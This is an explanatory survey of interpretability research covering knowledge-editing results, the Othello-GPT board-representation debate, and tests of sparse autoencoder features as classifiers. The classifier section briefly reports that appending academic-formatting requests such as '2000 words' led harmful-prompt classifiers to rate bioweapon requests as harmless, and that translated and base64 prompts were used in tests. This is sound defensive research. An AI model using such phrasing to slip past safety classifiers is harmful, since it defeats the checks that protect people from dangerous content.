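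In tests on other models, AlphaEdit passed 99.8% of edited prompts on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma-2 and 49% on Phi-3. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the model had scored 46% before any edits, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a longer test of four models, all scored 48% to 49% after 5,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had unexpectedly recovered to 98% and Llama 3 8B to 69%, but the other two had not. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had meanwhile fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1.

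Another option is to keep new facts outside the model. Zhong and colleagues' MeLLo splits a question into steps and checks each tentative answer against a stored list of edits. It depends heavily on the model's ability to reason. On a harder set of questions in *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025), it scored 39.5% with GPT-4o mini and 3.8% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

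## Does a transformer trained on Othello moves represent the board?

In the studies of truth and of facts, nobody had an answer key for what the model represents. A board game nearly provides one, because anyone who knows the moves can work out the position. In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

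Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model's input contains only the names of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no indication that there is a board, who made each move or which discs changed colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that working out the board is harder here than in chess, where the list of moves shows directly that a black knight stands on D4. In Othello, a disc that Black placed on E5 three moves ago may now be white.

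### The original experiments

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its activations are vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares are already full). At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring squares are no more alike than those for distant ones. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on roughly 112,000 championship games between humans.

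On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the model had not memorised its training games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

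They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. As a control, they trained the same kinds of probes on a network with random weights. For each kind of probe, the table gives the share of squares it got wrong at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
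|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 25.4% on a random network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Training the network reduced the nonlinear probes' error to 1.7% but barely helped the linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

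### Changing the represented board

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They worked with the synthetic version and changed one square at a time:

1. They gave the model part of a game and chose a square to change, for example from white to black. They worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
2. At the fourth layer, they adjusted the activation at the last move until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. They did this by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the activation in the direction that most reduces the probe's error.
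3. They let the next layer run, adjusted its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer. A single adjustment is not enough, because later layers also read activations from earlier moves, which still carry information about the old board.
4. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N highest-scoring moves. They counted each illegal move in the model's list and each legal move missing from it as an error.

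Judged against the altered board, the model made an average of 2.68 errors with its original activations and 0.12 with the changed ones. Both lists have N moves, so each illegal move in the model's list means that a legal one is missing, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the 1,000 test cases had no errors.

The procedure worked even better on 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards never occur in a game, so the model cannot have learned their legal moves from examples. This is strong evidence that the later layers compute legal moves from the represented board.

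### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) reanalysed the synthetic model. Nanda found the evidence for a board representation convincing but was suspicious of the methods, because a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. The random-network control made this unlikely, but the probe might still be doing some of the computation.

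The answer mattered beyond Othello because much interpretability research is based on the assumption that models represent features as directions, and Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing the colours from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected a truly nonlinear one.

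Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them, in layer 5, responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, but only on odd-numbered moves, when it was Black's turn. On even-numbered moves, it responded when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

This suggested that the model represents whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. That makes sense for a model that has to predict both players' moves, since the rules are the same for both. The colour of a disc then depends on two things:

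| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | black |
| Black | opponent | white |
| White | player to move | white |
| White | opponent | black |

A disc is white if White is to move and the disc belongs to the player to move, or if Black is to move and the disc belongs to the opponent. Colour is therefore the exclusive-or of turn and ownership, the same structure as in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments.

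As in those experiments, a linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or from its two parts, so it cannot read colour from directions for turn and ownership alone. A nonlinear probe can do so by computing |m + t|, where m is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and t is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The result is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had learned to combine turn and ownership in a similar way.

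The argument assumes that the model has no separate direction for colour. It could have had one, since Marks found that language models often have directions for exclusive-ors. But in later tests, linear probes for colour were only about 75% accurate, close to the 76.5% they would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc (53% plus half of 47%).

The explanation also predicts that a linear probe for colour should work if trained only on positions with the same player to move, because t is then constant. Nanda trained separate probes for Black's and White's turns, and both were nearly perfect. Their directions were almost exact opposites, as expected if "black" means "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's.

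In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained one linear probe for all turns, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". It reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a linear colour probe and 98.7% for a nonlinear one. Their random-network control is hard to interpret because it scored 34% to 37%, well below what a probe would get by always answering "empty".

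They also found attention heads that attend only to the mover's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. This is further evidence for the new labels, independent of the board probes.

### Editing the board by adding a vector

If the model represents a square's ownership as a direction, changing that representation should not require gradient descent. Nanda's first edits reversed an activation's component along the ownership direction for one square. Nanda tried this on a handful of examples, and some needed a different layer or a stronger edit to work. Nanda considered these edits the weakest part of the analysis.

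The paper with Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea on 1,000 cases. To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's, for instance, it added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. The table shows the average number of errors on the altered board, counted as before.

| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | Vector addition |
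|---|---|---|---|
| Change the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Vector addition worked at least as well as the original, more complicated method. Both methods had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably.

The board representation explains only part of what the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so it still influences the predictions.

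### A stronger claim with a different description

Nanda and colleagues' results overturn the original paper's conclusion that the representation is essentially nonlinear. They write that their results do not contradict the paper, which is true of its measurements, since linear probes for colour fail in both studies. Li and colleagues knew the correct state of the board, but they labelled pieces as black or white because people see the game that way, and those labels did not match the model's representation.

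The reanalysis also made the main claim more convincing. The ownership of each square is not a weighted sum of the moves played, so a linear probe can do little to compute it. If such a probe can read the board almost perfectly, the model must have done nearly all of the computation. Nanda's suspicion about the nonlinear probe was partly right, but that probe probably did no more than convert ownership into colour.

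The original intervention used gradient descent, which can change any of the 512 numbers in an activation and might push it into a state that would never arise naturally but happens to produce the right moves. The simpler edit, adding a fixed direction, makes this much less likely. It also tests whether the "mine" direction is labeled correctly, because adding it would not produce the right legal moves if it represented something else.

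### Replications in other models and in chess

The reanalysis used the original trained model, so its results might have been specific to that network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained new Othello models with one to eight layers and repeated the decoding and intervention experiments. In their eight-layer model, linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy for ownership and about 75% for colour.

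Even a model with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could also read the board from this model about as accurately as probes could after the first layer of the eight-layer model (91%). But changing the represented board did not have the expected effect on the small model's predictions, possibly because no later layer remained to use the altered board. A four-layer model with one head gave results similar to those of the eight-layer model.

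Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probe accuracy was near its peak there. Accurate decoding at a layer therefore doesn't reliably show whether the rest of the model still uses the information.

This may also explain a result that seems to count against the original claim. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared how a board probe and the next-move prediction depend on the final layer of game-playing models. The two were almost unrelated, which the paper interprets as a sign that the probe and the prediction rely on independent parts of the activation. But we would least expect the board to matter in the final layer, because the model has already worked out its prediction by then.

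Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, repeated both parts in chess. The study also tested whether the finding depends on synthetic data, because the linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this model had seen too few games, and trained chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read the games one character at a time.

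Karvonen trained linear probes to identify which of 12 kinds of piece, if any, stood on each square, using separate probes for White's and Black's moves because of Nanda's finding. The probes were 99.6% accurate on a 16-layer model, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights.

Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. Without this edit, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edits were less precise than in Othello, and in one example removing a pawn also made the other pawns less distinct. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a usable representation of the board from ordinary human games if it has enough of them.

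A more recent replication, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), trained new models on standard Othello and on variants, including one where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. It repeated the linear decoding and the vector addition. Some models learned two games at once, and in these a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the model's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probe. The models therefore seem to use much the same board representation for both games.

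In another test, Chawla and colleagues combined standard Othello with a version in which the names of the squares were shuffled. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, but after one set was rotated to match the other, their average cosine similarity was 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. Random directions given the same treatment reached 0.68. They trained each model only once, so the study does not show how much such results vary between training runs. They also cite a 2025 replication by Yuan and Søgaard across several architectures and training setups, and call the original finding "robust rather than idiosyncratic".

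These replications confirm that transformers trained on moves can represent the board linearly and use it to choose legal moves.

### How the directions fit together

The description has since become more detailed. A linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It converts the activation into a matrix B and calculates a score for each combination:

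score = rᵀBf

The probe therefore uses the same "mine" vector for all 64 squares. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to the same size with a standard method that ignores squares and states, its accuracy fell to 85%. Edits based on the new probe also left almost no errors.

The vectors for the squares partly reproduce the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are squares that touch it on the board, far more than in two control experiments. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself builds the board from separate square and state vectors. They used the same kind of model as before, and two of them co-wrote the 2023 paper, so their work refines the earlier study more than it independently checks it.

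It is less clear what we can conclude about language models from Othello-GPT. Nanda notes that the board takes up about 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions if each square gets its own two. That is a large share, but it makes sense for a model whose only task is to find legal moves. A language model has many other uses for that space and may often do well enough with shortcuts that take up less of it. Othello-GPT shows that training a model to predict the next token can produce a representation of the situation behind the text, but not how often this happens in practice. Accurate probes and successful edits also don't show whether the model computes the board by general rules or by a large collection of local ones.

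## Is the board representation a world model or a set of local rules?

Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing the represented board changes the model's moves. Researchers still disagree about whether the model has a "world model", partly because the term has at least four meanings:

| What "world model" may mean | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the board | A simple probe reads the board in new games, far better than it does from an untrained network |
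| The model uses the board | Editing the represented board changes the predicted moves to match |
| The model works out the board and the legal moves by rules that hold in every position | Different move orders that reach the same board lead to the same predictions, and the mechanism has no exceptions |
| The model can use the board for other purposes | After a little training on a new task, the model generalises in a way that depends on the board |

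The existing probes and edits support the first two meanings, at least for the model trained on random games, but they provide much less evidence about rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two things to learn in Othello, a process that updates the board after every move and a rule for which moves are legal, but it addresses only whether the model represents the board.

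### The case for local rules

In 2024, an interim report on the forum LessWrong argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, instead of one compact algorithm.

They found one such rule in the model's first two layers. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the model shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning owned by the player who just moved. This is a reasonable guess, because the new disc may have trapped its neighbours. It is wrong if A4 trapped discs only in another direction and B4 still belongs to the other player. Later layers correct the mistake, but the model takes longer to reach the right answer. Its estimates for many squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as we would expect if it were adding up many fallible rules.

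The evidence is more systematic for the next step, from the board to the legal moves. Each line of discs that a move can trap counts as one pattern. A disc placed in the corner A1 could trap one to six discs in each of three directions, giving 18 patterns, and the whole board has 1,036. The researchers looked for neurons that are active exactly when a pattern for one move is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which is close to 1 only if the neuron rarely fires without a pattern and rarely misses one. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2% of all patterns.

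Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. The move number helps predict legal moves, because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, but no rule of Othello depends on it.

The study has less evidence on how the model builds the board. The researchers described the A4 rule in detail, along with a circuit that distinguishes empty squares from filled ones, which they checked in 50 games. They did not measure how much of the board such rules explain and could not rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm.

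### Do different routes to the same board lead to the same predictions?

We can also look for exceptions in a model's behaviour. The legal continuations of a game depend on the current position, however the players reached it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two tests on this property. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same position. The distinction test checks whether it correctly distinguishes the continuations allowed after sequences that reach different positions.

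They illustrate the idea with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into columns until the grid is full. Suppose there are two columns, A and B, with room for two discs each. The only rule is that players can't add a disc to a full column.

1. The sequences AB and BA both leave one disc in each column. After either of them, the game can continue with AB or BA. A model fails the compression test if it allows a continuation after one sequence but not after the other.
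2. The sequence AA fills column A. The shortest continuations that are legal after AB but not after AA are A and BA. Distinction recall is the share of these that the model allows after AB and rejects after AA.
3. Suppose the model rejects another A immediately after AA, but one move later has lost track of the full column. It gets A right and BA wrong, so its recall is 50%.
4. Distinction precision checks the reverse. It is the share of the differences in the model's own predictions that are real differences between the positions.

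A model that always gives A and B equal probability passes the compression test perfectly, because it treats all sequences alike, but its recall is zero. It would also score well on the usual measure, the share of predicted moves that are legal. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, such a model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions without representing anything about the board.

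For Othello, Vafa and colleagues picked boards that two simulated games had reached by different routes. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model also gave every move a probability above 1% after the other. A single mismatch meant a score of zero for that pair. They tested both of Li and colleagues' original models:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
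|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games, which most of the research is about, nearly passes, but the championship model fails badly. The 1% threshold probably puts the championship model at a disadvantage because it learned which moves good players choose. It can easily give a legal but poor move a probability just above 1% after one sequence of moves and just below 1% after another that leads to the same board.

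A second experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues let each model play but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of replacement at each move, slightly under half of 60-move games contain a replacement, yet 34% of the championship model's games became illegal. With a 10% chance, 95% of its games became illegal, compared with 3% of the other model's.

It is unclear whether the championship model failed because it was trained on human games or because it was trained on far fewer games. Karvonen's success with a much larger set of human chess games suggests that quantity matters. Vafa and colleagues' results for taxi routes in Manhattan suggest that variety matters too. A model trained on 31 million near-shortest routes scored no higher on compression (0.05) than one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes (0.10), while a model trained on random walks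 scored 0.50.

Even the model trained on random games makes some mistakes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sampled 1,000 complete games from it, and 885 were legal throughout, which works out at about one illegal move in 500. They also compared moves that flip a particular disc with legal moves from the same position that don't, and found that the represented owner of the disc changed as the rules require. Eliminating every mistake may not be possible, because *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* points out that, in general, no model can learn from examples alone to allow all legal sequences and no others.

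### Does the model use the board for new tasks?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled move sequences, and looked at its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences that reach the same board, even though random labels provide no right answer for unseen boards. Its answers for different boards should not consistently agree across the sets of labels.

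A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still had the correct legal moves. They concluded that the models recover only enough of the board to determine which moves are legal.

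This test has an advantage over probes because its result does not depend on whether the model represents discs as black and white or as mine and theirs. But the low score for telling boards apart is weaker evidence against an accurate internal board than it seems. All the test sequences reordered one ten-move opening, so many of the boards were similar. A model that read its answers from an accurate internal board would often give similar boards the same answer, which would lower its score. The model also treated identical boards no more alike than an untrained network does, which is harder to explain if it has an accurate internal board.

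The same paper also contains results that favour a world model. Previous training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on two new tasks, from 75.4% to 95.6% for saying whether Black or White had more discs and from 85.5% to 96.5% for comparing the top and bottom halves of the board. The model had therefore learned something useful for more than legal moves, even though it did not rely on the board when the labels were random.

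### What sparse dictionaries recovered

Another 2024 experiment on LessWrong found that a sparse autoencoder recovered few of the square states that linear probes could detect in an Othello model. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, so it might be expected to find a direction for the state of each square if the model has one. The author trained a new Othello model and a dictionary of 1,024 features on its layer 6. Linear probes could detect 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state with an AUROC above 0.9. Only nine of these 180 had a dictionary feature that reached that level, and all nine features detected empty squares.

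The new model was much weaker than the original, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. But another team commented that it had tried dictionaries of several sizes on the original model and got very similar results. A third researcher found more features for single squares in the middle layers. The author raised the count from nine to 33 after trying earlier layers and a less restrictive autoencoder.

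The middle layers are a sensible place to look, because edits to the board representation also work best there. A sparse autoencoder may also learn one feature for a common group of discs instead of several features for single squares. One feature in the experiment was active when all the squares from F2 to F6 were white.

Newer dictionaries do better, recovering much of the board but not all of it cleanly. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of sparse autoencoder on the original model, mostly to detect illegal moves. For each square and owner, they took the F1 of the best single feature. The average was about 0.5 out of a possible 0.667, because empty squares count towards the average but cannot score. This is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.75 for the discs alone.

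In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) asked what the features mean in a smaller model that plays on a 6×6 board. Zhang trained transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a sparse dictionary, and sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Both left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang then fitted decision trees to predict each feature from about 700 yes/no facts about the game, such as whether anyone has played on a given square.

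The share of transcoder features that matched a tree with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. For sparse autoencoders, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Zhang links this decline to the LessWrong study, with simple local rules in early layers and more complicated combinations in later ones. But the trend depends partly on the list of facts, and Zhang estimates that the list lacked suitable descriptions for 13% to 20% of features.

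Zhang also edited features, but only in one game. Switching off nine features for an opponent's disc on one square raised the probability of moves legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.4%. The probability of moves legal only with the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the edit partly changed the model's representation of the board.

### Can a collection of local rules be a world model?

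Several readers of the LessWrong study defended the model. One pointed out that a processor running an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks, which might look like a mass of unrelated rules if it ran them all at once. Another argued that Othello-GPT could hardly work in any other way. A person updates the board one move at a time, but the model has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. When a layer finishes the board for an earlier move, the result comes too late for the same layer to use at a later move. The model therefore has to work with partial information and correct mistakes as it goes.

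The 1,036 patterns support this defence. They are the rule for legal moves written out separately for every line on the board, and a model that checked all of them correctly would always identify the legal moves. Local rules therefore count against a world model only if they have gaps or exceptions. The model's success on Li and colleagues' impossible boards suggests that its rules for identifying legal moves cover far more than familiar positions. Its rules for building the board are less well understood.

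Some of the disagreement is only about the term "world model". In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that follow local rules, and two of them had worked on the LessWrong study. They still write that the model updates a "world model" of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules can produce an internal board, although *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* presents superficial statistics and an internal board as alternatives. Zhang cites Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) as evidence for local heuristics, but Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models and concluded that the case for a world model had become considerably stronger.

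Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. Researchers could train Othello models on millions of human games to see whether the championship model merely had too little data. They could repeat the random-label test with boards that differ more from one another. A planned follow-up to the LessWrong study was to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules the study had found. The rules would be a nearly complete explanation if the copy played as well as the original, but something important would be missing if it made many more mistakes.

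## Do sparse autoencoder features classify text better than simple probes?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features directly, as they could against the known board in Othello-GPT. They have instead tested whether the features help with practical tasks such as classification, for example using a model's activations to decide whether a user is asking for something harmful.

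### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder turns f into an approximation â of the original activation:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is one direction in the dictionary, so â is a sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and a typical dictionary has about 16,000 directions.

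Training adjusts both matrices to minimise this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions are fixed at length 1 because longer directions would allow smaller strengths, which would lower the penalty without making the strengths any sparser.

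Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone with strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the autoencoder should learn to use the third direction. Researchers hope the directions that rebuild activations at a low penalty correspond to the concepts the model uses.

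The penalty also makes features too weak. With λ = 1, a feature whose exact strength is 5 has a loss of 5 at that strength, but a lower loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75 at a strength of 4.5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes several designs that address this. Gated SAEs determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

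### What the founding papers left open

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Some of these features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images.

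Examples like these show that many features have a recognisable meaning. They don't show that a feature is active every time its concept is present, or that anyone can do something with it that they couldn't do before. The usual numerical scores did not settle this either. One common score replaces an activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with activation set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activation set to zero − normal loss)

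If the three losses are 10, 2.2 and 2, the score is (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2), or 97.5%. An autoencoder can score this well and still drop the small part of the activation that a particular task needs. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a small informal test on two Pythia models, found that classifiers separated positive from negative reviews less accurately when they used the feature strengths instead of the original activations.

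### Why a few features might beat thousands of numbers

Researchers usually build a classifier from features in three steps:

1. They run labelled texts through the model and the autoencoder, and record the feature strengths.
2. They calculate each feature's average strength in the positive and in the negative texts, and keep the k features with the largest difference.
3. They train a linear probe on those k numbers.

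This is a sparse probe. An ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, is a dense probe.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in a March 2025 research update why they had expected sparse probes to generalise better. A probe can learn true signs of a concept, but it can also learn patterns that hold only in its training data. For instance, if the harmful prompts in a dataset are all instructions and some of the harmless ones are questions, a probe can learn to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up many faint patterns of this kind. A probe limited to a few features such as "danger" and "violence" should pick up fewer.

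A sparse probe also has less information to work with, because the autoencoder reconstructs its input imperfectly. Researchers therefore expected dense probes to do better with plenty of ordinary data, but thought sparse probes might do better when training data was scarce, unreliable or different from the test data.

### Anthropic's favourable result

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one written by humans. For each feature, they used its highest activation in the prompt (max-pooling).

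With max-pooling, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic prompts. The largest reported gap was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. On these, the feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90 on AUROC, the ranking measure from the malware test. But on the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet.

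The features also helped find a flaw in the data. One feature, active on requests for academic formatting such as "2000 words", counted strongly towards "harmless". Bricken and colleagues added each of three such requests to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 new prompts harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting the raw activations caused this error far less often.

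This is evidence for features, but it covers one topic, and the autoencoders were trained on extra biology text. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes/no datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and sentences that follow logically from others. Most experiments used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and pretrained autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope collection. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million.

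The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings.

With so many methods, some sparse probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated the procedure with sparse probes added to the candidates. The change in test score is the benefit of having autoencoders available. This change can be negative because a method may score best on validation data by chance and then do worse on the test data.

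With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this rule selected a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The harder conditions did not change the picture:

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
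| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse |

The selection rule needs trustworthy validation data, so for label noise and shifted data the researchers compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. In a companion post, Kantamneni and Engels write that sparse probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they picked the best method by its test score. When they used validation scores instead, they could not reliably predict which method would win.

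A feature that classifies text well can fail on shifted data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The feature had learned an English expression, so its label was too broad.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop in AUROC from ordinary to shifted data. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop.

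### Other advantages that baselines could match

One sparse autoencoder feature often disagreed with the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the sentences where they disagreed often looked ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. But logistic regression trained on the faulty labels also identified mislabelled sentences.

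The single feature beat logistic regression by a wide margin on the mislabelled examples. But both had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled examples. Any classifier that follows the training labels less closely has an advantage on examples where those labels are wrong.

In another dataset, a feature for full stops separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same quirk without an autoencoder. They ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. They still found features more convenient for spotting such quirks, since public tools already display examples for each feature. Kantamneni and Engels doubt that running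 a probe over ordinary text would reveal a quirk that was only the second or third strongest influence on the probe.

They then looked for an explanation of Anthropic's more favourable result. Max-pooling lets a classifier use information from the whole prompt, while a last-token probe sees only what the model has carried to the end. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooling raised the share on which sparse probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, and this works badly because the individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to look at:

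score = Σₜ wₜ(v·aₜ), where the weights w are the softmax of q·aₜ over all tokens

Here aₜ is the activation at token t, q and v are learned vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. With this attention probe among the baselines, sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

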